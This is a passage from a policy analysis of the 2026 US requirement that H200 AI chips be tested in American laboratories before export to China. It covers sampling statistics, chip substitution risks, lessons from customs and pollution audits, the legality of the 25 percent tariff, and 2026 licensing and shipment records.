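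Other methods leave the chip intact but have limits. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging either lacks the resolution or requires a particle accelerator. A laboratory can also look for unusual power use or timing. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the smallest change that such measurements typically reveal at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, a change involving several million transistors could therefore go undetected. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *TROJAN-GUARD*, report software that finds 92.3 percent of planted Trojans. It analyzes the code that engineers write before manufacture. An export laboratory wouldn't normally have that code, and the code wouldn't reveal a change made in the factory.

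This research casts little doubt on the performance test. Making an H200 substantially faster by adding circuits would take a great many of them, and the extra silicon or power consumption would be hard to hide. A small hidden switch could raise performance by enabling spare units already on the chip, but only by as much as those units can add. The research does undermine any claim that a short laboratory visit can certify a chip as free of backdoors.

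### How many chips to test

BIS lets the laboratory test a representative sample. If a fraction p of the chips in a shipment are bad, and the laboratory tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each tested chip has a probability of 1 − p of being good. Multiplying that by itself n times gives the chance that the whole sample is good, and the remainder is the chance of a catch. For a shipment of 10,000 chips:

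| Chips tested | Chance of a catch if 100 are bad (1 percent) | Chance of a catch if 10 are bad (0.1 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 500 | 99 percent | 39 percent |
| 3,000 | almost certain | 95 percent |

The formula treats each draw as independent, so it slightly understates the chance of finding a bad chip when the sample is a large part of the shipment. With 10 bad chips among 10,000, the laboratory would need about 2,600 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, rather than the 3,000 the formula gives.

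If all 300 chips pass, the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the shipment is bad, but it can't rule out bad chips entirely.

Whether a 26 percent chance of detection is good enough depends on how useful ten chips are to the buyer. Ten accelerators fill little more than one server. Someone trying to build a useful cluster would want hundreds or thousands, and a sample of 300 would very probably expose that many in one shipment. An exporter could spread them out, but if ten bad chips were hidden in each of ten such shipments and the laboratory tested 300 chips from each, it would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

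These figures assume that the test always recognises a bad chip. If it recognised only half of them, the 95 percent in the table would fall to about 78 percent. Larger samples can make up for this if the test misses chips at random. But if every H200 has the same hidden feature and the test never finds it, testing all 10,000 would be no better than testing one.

The chance of finding substituted chips depends partly on how the chips are packed. Nvidia supplies many H200s on boards that hold eight. A laboratory might choose 38 boards and test every chip on them, for a total of 304. But if a cheat had replaced whole boards, those tests would amount to only 38 independent draws. With 1 percent of the boards bad, the laboratory's chance of finding one would be about 32 percent. Testing one chip on each of 300 boards would restore the 95 percent chance, but the laboratory would have to handle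 many more boards.

### Random choice, seals and serial numbers

The sampling formula fails if the exporter can influence which chips the laboratory picks. A technician who opens the nearest boxes will miss bad chips at the bottom of the last pallet. The usual remedy is to list every serial number first and let a random-number generator choose from the list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend choosing chips by serial number for checks after export, and the method would work equally well before export.

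The list is also useful after testing, because a laboratory's findings apply only to the chips that were there. If someone swaps 200 of them in a warehouse the next night, the certificate is accurate only for the original lot. Without serial numbers, the certificate could be used for any shipment of 10,000 H200s. The rule requires neither serial numbers nor seals, so the laboratory and exporter have to guard against substitution themselves.

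A laboratory could link its certificate to a particular shipment fairly cheaply. It would scan every serial number on arrival, draw its sample, return the tested chips to their boxes, and close each box with a numbered seal that breaks when someone opens it. It would then attach the serial and seal numbers to the certificate. Before the aircraft left, an official or another independent person would check the seals and scan a few chips. The scanning might add a day or so to the job. It would be harder to find someone to do the last check, because BIS hasn't given that task to anyone.

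Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats can forge serial numbers or move a label from one chip to another, and they advise inspectors to check labels for signs of alteration and confirm that equipment works. Reading the number electronically from a running chip is better than trusting a sticker, and a cryptographic identity built into the chip is better still. A dishonest exporter who controls the warehouse has plenty of time to tamper with the seals, so storing the chips at the laboratory until departure would be safer.

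Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing chips after a sale by comparing the licence with invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse records. These checks should make a missing box or an unexplained stop easy to spot between the laboratory and the airport, because the distance is short and few parties are involved. Avellar and Grunewald caution that such checks work mainly against people of low to moderate skill, because documents can be forged.

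### A stronger chip under an H200 licence

This inspection is best suited to catching a simple substitution, in which an exporter gets a licence for H200s but ships a stronger model, such as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tests of speed and memory would expose it, provided that the sample included at least one of the substitutes and nobody swapped the chips after the tests.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of this. That isn't conclusive, because exporters have had less than a year to use the rule and the laboratories' results are not public. The inspection may also have discouraged attempts. But the incentives make such a fraud unlikely. The exporter would have to put its name on a licence application, describe the buyer to BIS and then deliver the evidence to a laboratory. Nvidia would risk its whole business over chips it can readily sell elsewhere.

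Smugglers can more easily skip the licence application altogether. On the day Trump approved the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced arrests in a smuggling ring accused of doing this. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The accused allegedly used replica servers to hide what was missing. Neither case involved anyone passing off a stronger chip as an H200 to a testing laboratory.

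More broadly, BIS may no longer have been satisfied with what exporters certified about themselves. In *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, a law firm's note to clients, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) take the use of outside laboratories as a sign of this, but they don't cite an exporter that had misstated a chip's performance. If the laboratories do find a discrepancy, an honest mistake seems more likely than fraud. For example, a pallet might hold two models, or a new batch's specifications might no longer match the application.

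## What inspection and auditing have achieved in other fields

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether testing AI chips before export changes what gets exported. The closest evidence comes from economists who have measured the results of customs programmes that inspect goods before shipment and of pollution audits paid for by the factories being audited.

### Inspecting imports before shipment

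Many developing countries struggle to collect import duty. An importer may declare that a $10,000 shipment is worth $6,000 and bribe a customs officer to accept the figure. In 1985 Indonesia became the first country to hire a private company to inspect goods for customs purposes before they left the exporting country. The company reports the type, quantity and value of the goods to the importing government, which can then check the importer's declaration against the report. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried such a programme, typically for a fee of about 1 percent of the value inspected.

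On average, inspection seems to have worked. In *Integrity for Hire* (2008), the economist Dean Yang used data on 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000, including 19 with figures from before and after they adopted inspection. Revenue from import duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years, and the extra revenue was 2.6 times the cost of inspection.

Governments chose whether to adopt inspection, and the poorer and more corrupt ones were more likely to do so. Yang therefore compared each country with its own past. Revenue from other taxes barely changed when inspection began, so an economic boom or a general tax reform probably doesn't explain the rise. The result also held within periods when the head of state, finance minister and head of customs all stayed the same. A separate customs reform that started at the same time could still explain part of the rise.

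The average combines very different results from different countries. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2003) presents a model in which inspection can either reduce or increase fraud. In the paper's data, undervaluation fell in the Philippines and rose in Argentina. For Indonesia, an early version of the paper found no significant effect and a later one found an increase.

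One likely reason for the differences is that an inspection report has no effect until an official acts on it. *Committing to Civil Service Reform*, a World Bank paper, concludes that preshipment inspection works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, and that used alone it would be "more of a fiscal burden than a panacea". In a randomized trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped customs officers catch fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

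Corruption is probably a smaller worry at BIS than in the customs services that bought these programmes. But BIS also has to act on the inspection results it receives, which is harder for it than for a customs service. Customs inspectors check value and quantity for the importing country, so an official who doubts their report can open the container on arrival. Chip laboratories check capability for the exporting country, so if BIS doubts a certificate, it has to examine the chips before they leave. BIS also has no equivalent of duty revenue with which to measure whether the inspections work.

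### How evasion moved in the Philippines

The Philippine programme originally exempted any shipment declared at less than $5,000. Importers exploited the exemption by splitting large orders into small batches or understating their value. In 1990 the government lowered the limit without warning, to $2,500 in May and $500 in November.

At the time, only imports from nine Asian economies needed inspection. A separate study of this change, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008), used imports from everywhere else as a comparison group.

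| Share of import value | Inspected countries, before and after | Other countries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1 percent, then 3.7 percent | 1.9 percent, then 1.9 percent |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9 percent, then 9.1 percent | 5.2 percent, then 5.7 percent |

Shipments to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can import materials duty-free, were also exempt from inspection. Yang estimated that the new limit moved 1.7 percent of imports from the inspected countries out of the small-shipment category, while 2.7 percent moved into the zones. He couldn't rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

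Yang estimated that the government lost a net $36.8 million over 15 months. It paid at least $225 per inspection, or 45 percent of the value of a $500 shipment. The extra fees came to $28.0 million, more than the $21.9 million in duty that the government recovered by closing the loophole, so it would have lost money even if no importer had switched to the zones. The switch cost it another $33.3 million in duty, and smaller savings on fees offset part of the loss.

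These revenue figures depend on assumptions about how much importers had been understating. Some of the movement may have been legal, since a manufacturer could relocate to a zone and stop owing duty. Yang's only evidence that goods leaked from the zones into Philippine shops came from local informants. But the shift was larger for goods with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers were avoiding duty and not just the nuisance of inspection.

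Yang explains the shift with a model of an importer choosing between two ways to evade duty. Splitting shipments costs little to set up, but the importer has to pay for extra packing and paperwork every time. Using a zone takes a large initial outlay, such as setting up a firm there, and is cheap afterwards. The importer gains by switching if:

T > 2 × √[(F₂ − F₁) × c₁c₂ / (c₁ − c₂)]

T is the duty the importer would owe if it evaded none. F₁ and F₂ are the set-up costs of the old and new methods, and c₁ and c₂ measure how steeply their running costs rise as the importer evades more. Stricter inspection of the old method raises c₁, which lowers the right-hand side and makes switching worthwhile for more importers. Those with the most duty at stake switch first. Importers that switch may then evade more than before, because the new method is cheaper to run.

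The poor result in the Philippines is compatible with the good average across countries. Less than half of Philippine imports required inspection during the study, whereas the usual reported share is 80 to 90 percent. In March 1992 the Philippines extended inspection to imports from all countries, which left evaders with fewer alternatives. Javorcik and Narciso (2013), in *Accession to the World Trade Organization and Tariff Evasion*, found that joining the organization also displaced tariff evasion.

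The H200 tests cover only licensed exports to China and Macau. No laboratory tests chips that smugglers take through third countries or that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. An order of 10,000 H200s is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of setting up a front company would hardly deter a determined buyer. Under Yang's model, evasion in such a trade should shift easily to other routes.

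The tests may displace little evasion, however. Philippine importers had been cheating on the route where the government tightened controls, but the chip smuggling that prosecutors have alleged bypassed licensing altogether. Chip smugglers probably relied mainly on uninspected routes from the start, and the tests do not affect those routes.

The new licences could reduce smuggling, because a Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them. This wouldn't apply to a buyer who wants Blackwell chips or can't pass the customer checks. Testing slightly weakens the benefit by making legal purchases slower and more expensive. These effects would be hard to measure, because nobody records smuggled chips the way Philippine customs recorded the shipments that went to the zones.

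### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

In most customs programmes, the importing government hires and pays the inspectors. The exporter of H200s apparently hires its own laboratory, which is closer to the arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could be disqualified by the regulator for false reports. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory, but it requires neither certification nor rotation.

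*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but when independent engineers measured the smoke at the same plants, only 41 percent did. Auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

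The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half under the usual system and changed the rules for the others:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without announcing their visits.
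- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors reported pollutants as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new rules cut that gap by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Better incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest ones.

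The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The size of this fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group; it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since it often cut off the power or threatened closure when a plant's pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom did so for a small excess.

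Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also warn that the gains might fade after two years, for instance if auditors and engineers began to collude.

### Who should choose and pay the laboratory

| Scheme | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can check the inspector's work |
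|---|---|---|---|
| Most customs programmes | The importing government | The importing government | Customs officers, on arrival |
| Gujarat's usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, who rarely did |
| The Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers |
| H200 testing | Apparently the exporter | Apparently the exporter | BIS, before the chips leave |

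The H200 scheme is timed like customs inspection and paid for like audits under Gujarat's usual system. This doesn't mean that laboratories are faking results. In Gujarat, an honest reading was often bad news for the client, but an honest test of an H200 should normally confirm what Nvidia already publishes, so a laboratory that wants to please Nvidia has little reason to invent a number.

The laboratory has a reason to test only a tiny sample if everyone expects the chips to pass, because doing so is quicker and cheaper. BIS set no minimum sample size. The laboratory's certificates would probably be accurate as long as the exporters were honest, but they would offer little protection against a dishonest one.

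Nvidia's dominance makes the dependence worse. A laboratory that upset Nvidia might have only AMD left to approach, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of other plants. But a false certificate could harm Nvidia far more than a false pollution report would harm a textile mill, so the company may prefer a strict laboratory. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors guard their reputations better in concentrated markets, but add that, based on American experience, concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching.

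BIS could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment by charging exporters a fee, putting the money in a common fund and assigning the laboratories itself. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat if only two or three laboratories can do the work, because Nvidia would soon be a major client of them all.

Repeat testing should work better for chips than it did for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and the engineers who repeated the auditor's tests typically arrived ten days later. A chip's memory bandwidth barely changes, so a second laboratory testing the same chip should get nearly the same result. If the first laboratory had tested 300 chips, repeating 20 percent of the tests would mean 60 more tests before the shipment left. To catch skimping on tests as well, BIS would have to set a minimum sample and ask for the measurements from every chip tested.

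Taking the choice of inspector away from the interested parties can create a new target for manipulation. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) identified import declarations in Madagascar that had reached particular customs inspectors more often than chance would explain. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. When an outside body took over assigning inspectors, a new form of manipulation appeared and the corruption revived. The corruption cost about 3 percent of all taxes collected, and most of the loss involved a small number of inspectors and brokers.

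## Why the chips pass through the United States

H200s made in Taiwan must go through the United States before reaching buyers in China because they have to be tested on US territory. An exporter can't avoid the trip by sending an American laboratory's staff to Taiwan. *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, adds that case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. The chips are subject to a 25 percent import tariff when they enter the United States.

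### How the detour produces revenue

President Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule, and both took effect on 15 January. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Federal Register published his proclamation as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

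Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, at an assumed price of $30,000 each:

1. The chips arrive from Taiwan. The importer declares them to customs at $300 million and owes $75 million.
2. Once the chips have passed their test, the exporter flies them to China.
3. The government keeps the $75 million.

Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, so the proclamation needed a special provision to rule this out.

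The tariff would come to about $600 million if charged on the full $2.4 billion of sales to China that AsiaOne reported. The actual sum could be smaller, because customs charges duty on the goods' value at import, which may be less than the Chinese customer pays.

The tariff covers two narrow ranges of chips. The first, which includes the standard H200, covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes AMD's MI325X, covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. The older H100 has too little bandwidth to be covered, but an exporter would still have to bring it to the United States for testing. Nvidia's slower H200 NVL has too low a TPP, so the tariff also seems not to cover it, perhaps by oversight.

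Most chips that stay in the country are exempt. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and public bodies, plus any other use that the Commerce Secretary thinks strengthens the American supply chain. The data centre exemption covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company with a smaller one might have to pay. But the proclamation defines research and development so broadly that such a company could probably claim that exemption instead.

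Customs law also lets companies bring goods in briefly without paying duty. A company can hold goods in a foreign-trade zone, a site inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for duty purposes, and normally owes nothing if it then ships them abroad. The rule seems to close this route by requiring testing in US "customs territory". Another may be open, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, keeps the special provisions in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule available, and some of these cover temporary imports. If customs officials read one of them as applying to chips that enter only for testing, the detour could raise no revenue.

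### Why the government did not simply charge for licences

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so a new law couldn't authorise an export tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence.

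The administration had already tried a more direct approach when it said in August 2025 that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for licences. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers in December 2026 that he had refused because he saw no legal basis for the payment, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), a summary of an MS NOW report. An import tariff does have a statutory basis, and it is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee.

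### Whether the tariff avoids the two bans

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the most careful analysis so far, sets out both sides without reaching a conclusion.

Section 232 clearly allows tariffs in general. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that it lets a president charge fees on imports, and repeated in February 2026 that it authorises duties, in the decision that denied the president tariff powers under an emergency law. It is less clear that this tariff adjusts imports. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, and taxing chips that stop for a test and leave again does little to reduce that dependence. Trump had also announced the 25 percent charge two weeks before the Secretary sent him the findings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court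 might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows.

Defenders of the tariff can reply that it gives chipmakers a reason to make export-bound chips in America, where the tariff wouldn't apply. They can also note that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have weakened that deference.

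The dispute over the licence-fee ban is about the words "in connection with". The government can argue that customs charges the duty because a chip enters the country, not because anyone has applied for a licence. An importer who brought in H200s to re-export them would owe the duty even if BIS then refused the licence. The counterargument is that nobody would route China-bound H200s through the United States unless BIS required it. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has only moved collection from the licensing stage to customs. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, so it's hard to predict which argument would win.

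Later testimony has helped the critics. According to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026), Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales to China, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25. If so, they negotiated the rate as the price of permission to sell, which would be a strange way to set a tariff meant to reduce America's dependence on foreign chips.

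The Export Clause raises a similar problem. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on corporate income, but it has struck down taxes on things closely tied to exporting, including shipping documents and marine insurance for export cargo. A tariff on chips imported only so that they can be exported may belong in the second group. The exemptions suggest that it does, since they leave the tariff applying to few chips other than those bound for China.

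Routing the chips through the United States may even have made the Export Clause problem worse. Some court decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil. The H20s went to China from abroad, but the government requires the H200s to pass through the United States first, which makes the clause more likely to apply to them.

A charge is allowed under the Export Clause if it is a user fee, meaning payment for a government service. This defence looks weak because the government doesn't appear to have claimed it, and because the tariff rises with the price of the chip, although an expensive chip is no harder to inspect than a cheap one.

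Dong concludes that the charge is an illegal licence fee and an unauthorised tax, and that it "may" violate the Export Clause. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and wrote to encourage lawsuits, but the arguments hold up fairly well against the neutral analysis. The government can answer each point, but most of its answers depend on treating the import and the export as separate events, even though its own rule links them.

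### Who could challenge the tariff

Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff, so they are the obvious companies to challenge it in court, but they have little reason to. If a court struck it down, the government could stop granting the licences. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted charge that applied to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

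Anyone else must show a federal court that the arrangement harms them and that a ruling would help. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers, and buyers who face higher prices because Chinese orders compete for the same supply. The argument is that the payment caused the harm because Trump would not have allowed the sales without it.

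The weak point in these companies' claim is the remedy. If a court removed the tariff but left the licences in place, Chinese buyers would make the same purchases at a lower price. The companies would benefit only if the government then withdrew the licences, which a court might consider too speculative. States that tax Nvidia's income have a simpler claim. If Nvidia absorbs the charge, its taxable profit falls, which reduces the states' revenue, and ending the tariff would directly fix that.

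As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to strike down the tariff, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January, citing the licence-fee ban, but they asked only to see company records.

On 12 November the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published a letter in which Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, opened an investigation into what they said appeared to be an "unconstitutional export tax system". They told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the tariff and on Nvidia's licences. Those records could show whether officials chose the testing requirement because it would trigger the tariff. The public documents don't settle that question.

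### Revenue or security

Many outside observers think the government introduced the inspection mainly to collect the tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that BIS routed the chips through an American laboratory so that the tariff would apply. The Congressional Research Service quotes a media report that this explanation is "widely accepted". These claims are mostly inferences from the policy's design, so repeating them adds little evidence.

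The design still suggests that the chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect the tariff. The tariff and the rule took effect on the same day, and the tariff's ranges fit closely around the two chips that the rule names. Most importantly, measuring memory bandwidth gives the same result in Taiwan as in Texas, so the test doesn't require a stop in the United States. Trump also described the deal in terms of money, saying in a remark that Dong quotes that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

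The administration has given a different security reason for each measure. It has presented the inspection as a safeguard on what goes to China. The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's reliance on foreign factories, which wholly or partly make about 90 percent of the chips the country needs. Neither reason explains why chips going from Taiwan to China should pass through the United States.

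There is a reasonable security case for testing in America, though officials haven't made it in detail. BIS can visit an American laboratory without a foreign government's permission, and it can stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves. American courts can punish a laboratory that lies. The U.S. government could get some of these advantages by posting inspectors in Taiwan, but it would need Taiwan's cooperation.

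BIS requires testing even for the H100, which isn't subject to the tariff. This is further evidence against the simplest version of the revenue theory, that testing is only a way to collect the tariff. Most likely, officials chose where the testing takes place in order to raise revenue, but also saw some value in the testing itself.

The motive for routing the chips through the United States doesn't change what the test can detect, such as a Blackwell chip in a box of H200s, but it can affect how much care officials take. If they mainly needed a reason for the chips to enter the country, a test like this one, with no minimum sample and no published results, would serve them as well as a strict one. BIS's haste in writing the rule could explain those gaps just as easily.

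The revenue creates a clearer problem when BIS decides on a licence, because each refusal costs the government a quarter of the shipment's value. BIS has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, according to BigGo Finance, although few have shipped. If each sells for $30,000, the tariff on all of them would be about $4.4 billion. That is less than a thousandth of federal revenue, but it may matter more to a president who has personally negotiated the rate and advertised it as a success. The Information reported pressure on BIS staff to approve sales faster, but there is no public evidence that the tariff was the reason.

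The incentive is weaker at the laboratory because the duty is due when the chips arrive, before anyone tests them, so the government keeps the money even if they fail. The exporter, however, would have paid a quarter of the chips' value and be left with chips in a warehouse. This gives it a strong reason to send the right chips, but also to choose a lenient laboratory.

### What the detour costs

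The tariff, $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, accounts for almost all of the measurable cost. Neither BIS nor the exporters appear to have published figures for laboratory fees, extra freight or delay, so the following estimates rest on rough assumptions. If a laboratory tested 300 of the 10,000 chips at $1,000 each, testing would cost $300,000. If the detour added a week and the exporter financed the chips at 8 percent a year, the delay would cost about $460,000. Even if both estimates were several times too low, these costs would be small compared with the $75 million tariff.

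Nvidia and its Chinese customers have to divide the cost of the tariff between them. Dong notes that Nvidia warned it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the earlier 15 percent charge on the H20. If customers do pay, the H200 becomes less attractive next to Huawei's chips, and buyers have more reason to use smugglers, who pay no duty. The higher price may slightly reduce legal sales to honest and dishonest customers alike.

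The longer route also adds more airports, warehouses and handovers where someone could steal, damage or swap the chips. The exporter also pays the duty before it knows the chips will reach the buyer. The laboratory could reject them, the US government could change its policy, or the Chinese government could block the import. The exporter could then look for an American customer, but it isn't clear whether it could get the duty back.

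## Licences and shipments in 2026

By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved the export of nearly 880,000 H200-class chips to Chinese companies. Far fewer seem to have reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government let only small numbers in, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. There appears to be no public report of a laboratory test stopping or delaying any chip.

### The first licences

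The first delay was in Washington. In February the Financial Times reported that the State Department, one of the agencies that reviews export licences, was insisting on tighter terms. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, later said the review and licensing took "more than half a year", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

By May, US officials had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could order up to 75,000 H200s, according to a summary by Particle News, but none had received any.

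The details came out on 19 November, when a House committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release, companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports. The committee picked out four well-known buyers:

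| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17 percent |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9 percent |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5 percent |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5 percent |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69 percent |

Tencent's total is twice the reported limit of 75,000 per customer, perhaps because BIS licensed Tencent's subsidiaries separately. The committee's total also includes AMD's MI325X. If AMD accounts for about 300,000 of the chips, the total is consistent with BigGo Finance's count of nearly 580,000 licensed H200s.

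The approvals began a few weeks before the January 2026 rule took effect. It is unclear whether any licences BIS granted in December required laboratory testing.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped", which describes their status on 11 May.

### Permission from Beijing

China can still block chips that the United States has licensed for export. In January, within days of the BIS rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country. In May, Particle News attributed the lack of deliveries to Chinese authorities, who had signalled that companies should pause their purchases while officials tightened reviews of foreign technology in critical systems.

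On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports had been minimal, publicly confirming for the first time that Chinese firms had bought H200s. He spoke of "very few shipments" but gave no number, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. He also did not rule out approving more. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, likewise described deliveries as negligible even though BIS had licensed more buyers.

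Nvidia's accounts partly support Kessler. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). But Nvidia's data-centre business takes in tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so less than 1 percent could still mean more than 10,000 chips, which is a large number for a single AI developer.

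In August China let in the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was approving imports case by case, as BIS does with exports. Beijing also required each company to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

That condition is hard to meet alongside the American one. BIS licensed the chips for China but still presumes denial for Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere, so a company can't simply install the rest of its allowance in Malaysia. Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, at least formally, because it is outside the mainland but American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020.

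Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. This fits reasonably well with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

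### The halt in November

On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

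The halt seems to have been Nvidia's decision, since BIS does not appear to have suspended or revoked the H200 licences as of early December. Chinese restrictions are the most likely explanation. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, blamed Beijing for the low sales, and Nvidia says that China strictly limits imports to favour domestic chips. But the timing suggests other causes are possible, because Kress spoke ten days after the New York Times reported on suspicious licensed companies and two days before the House committee released its records.

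On 16 November, BIS issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries. Unusually, BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which suggests that BIS no longer had full control of chip policy.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

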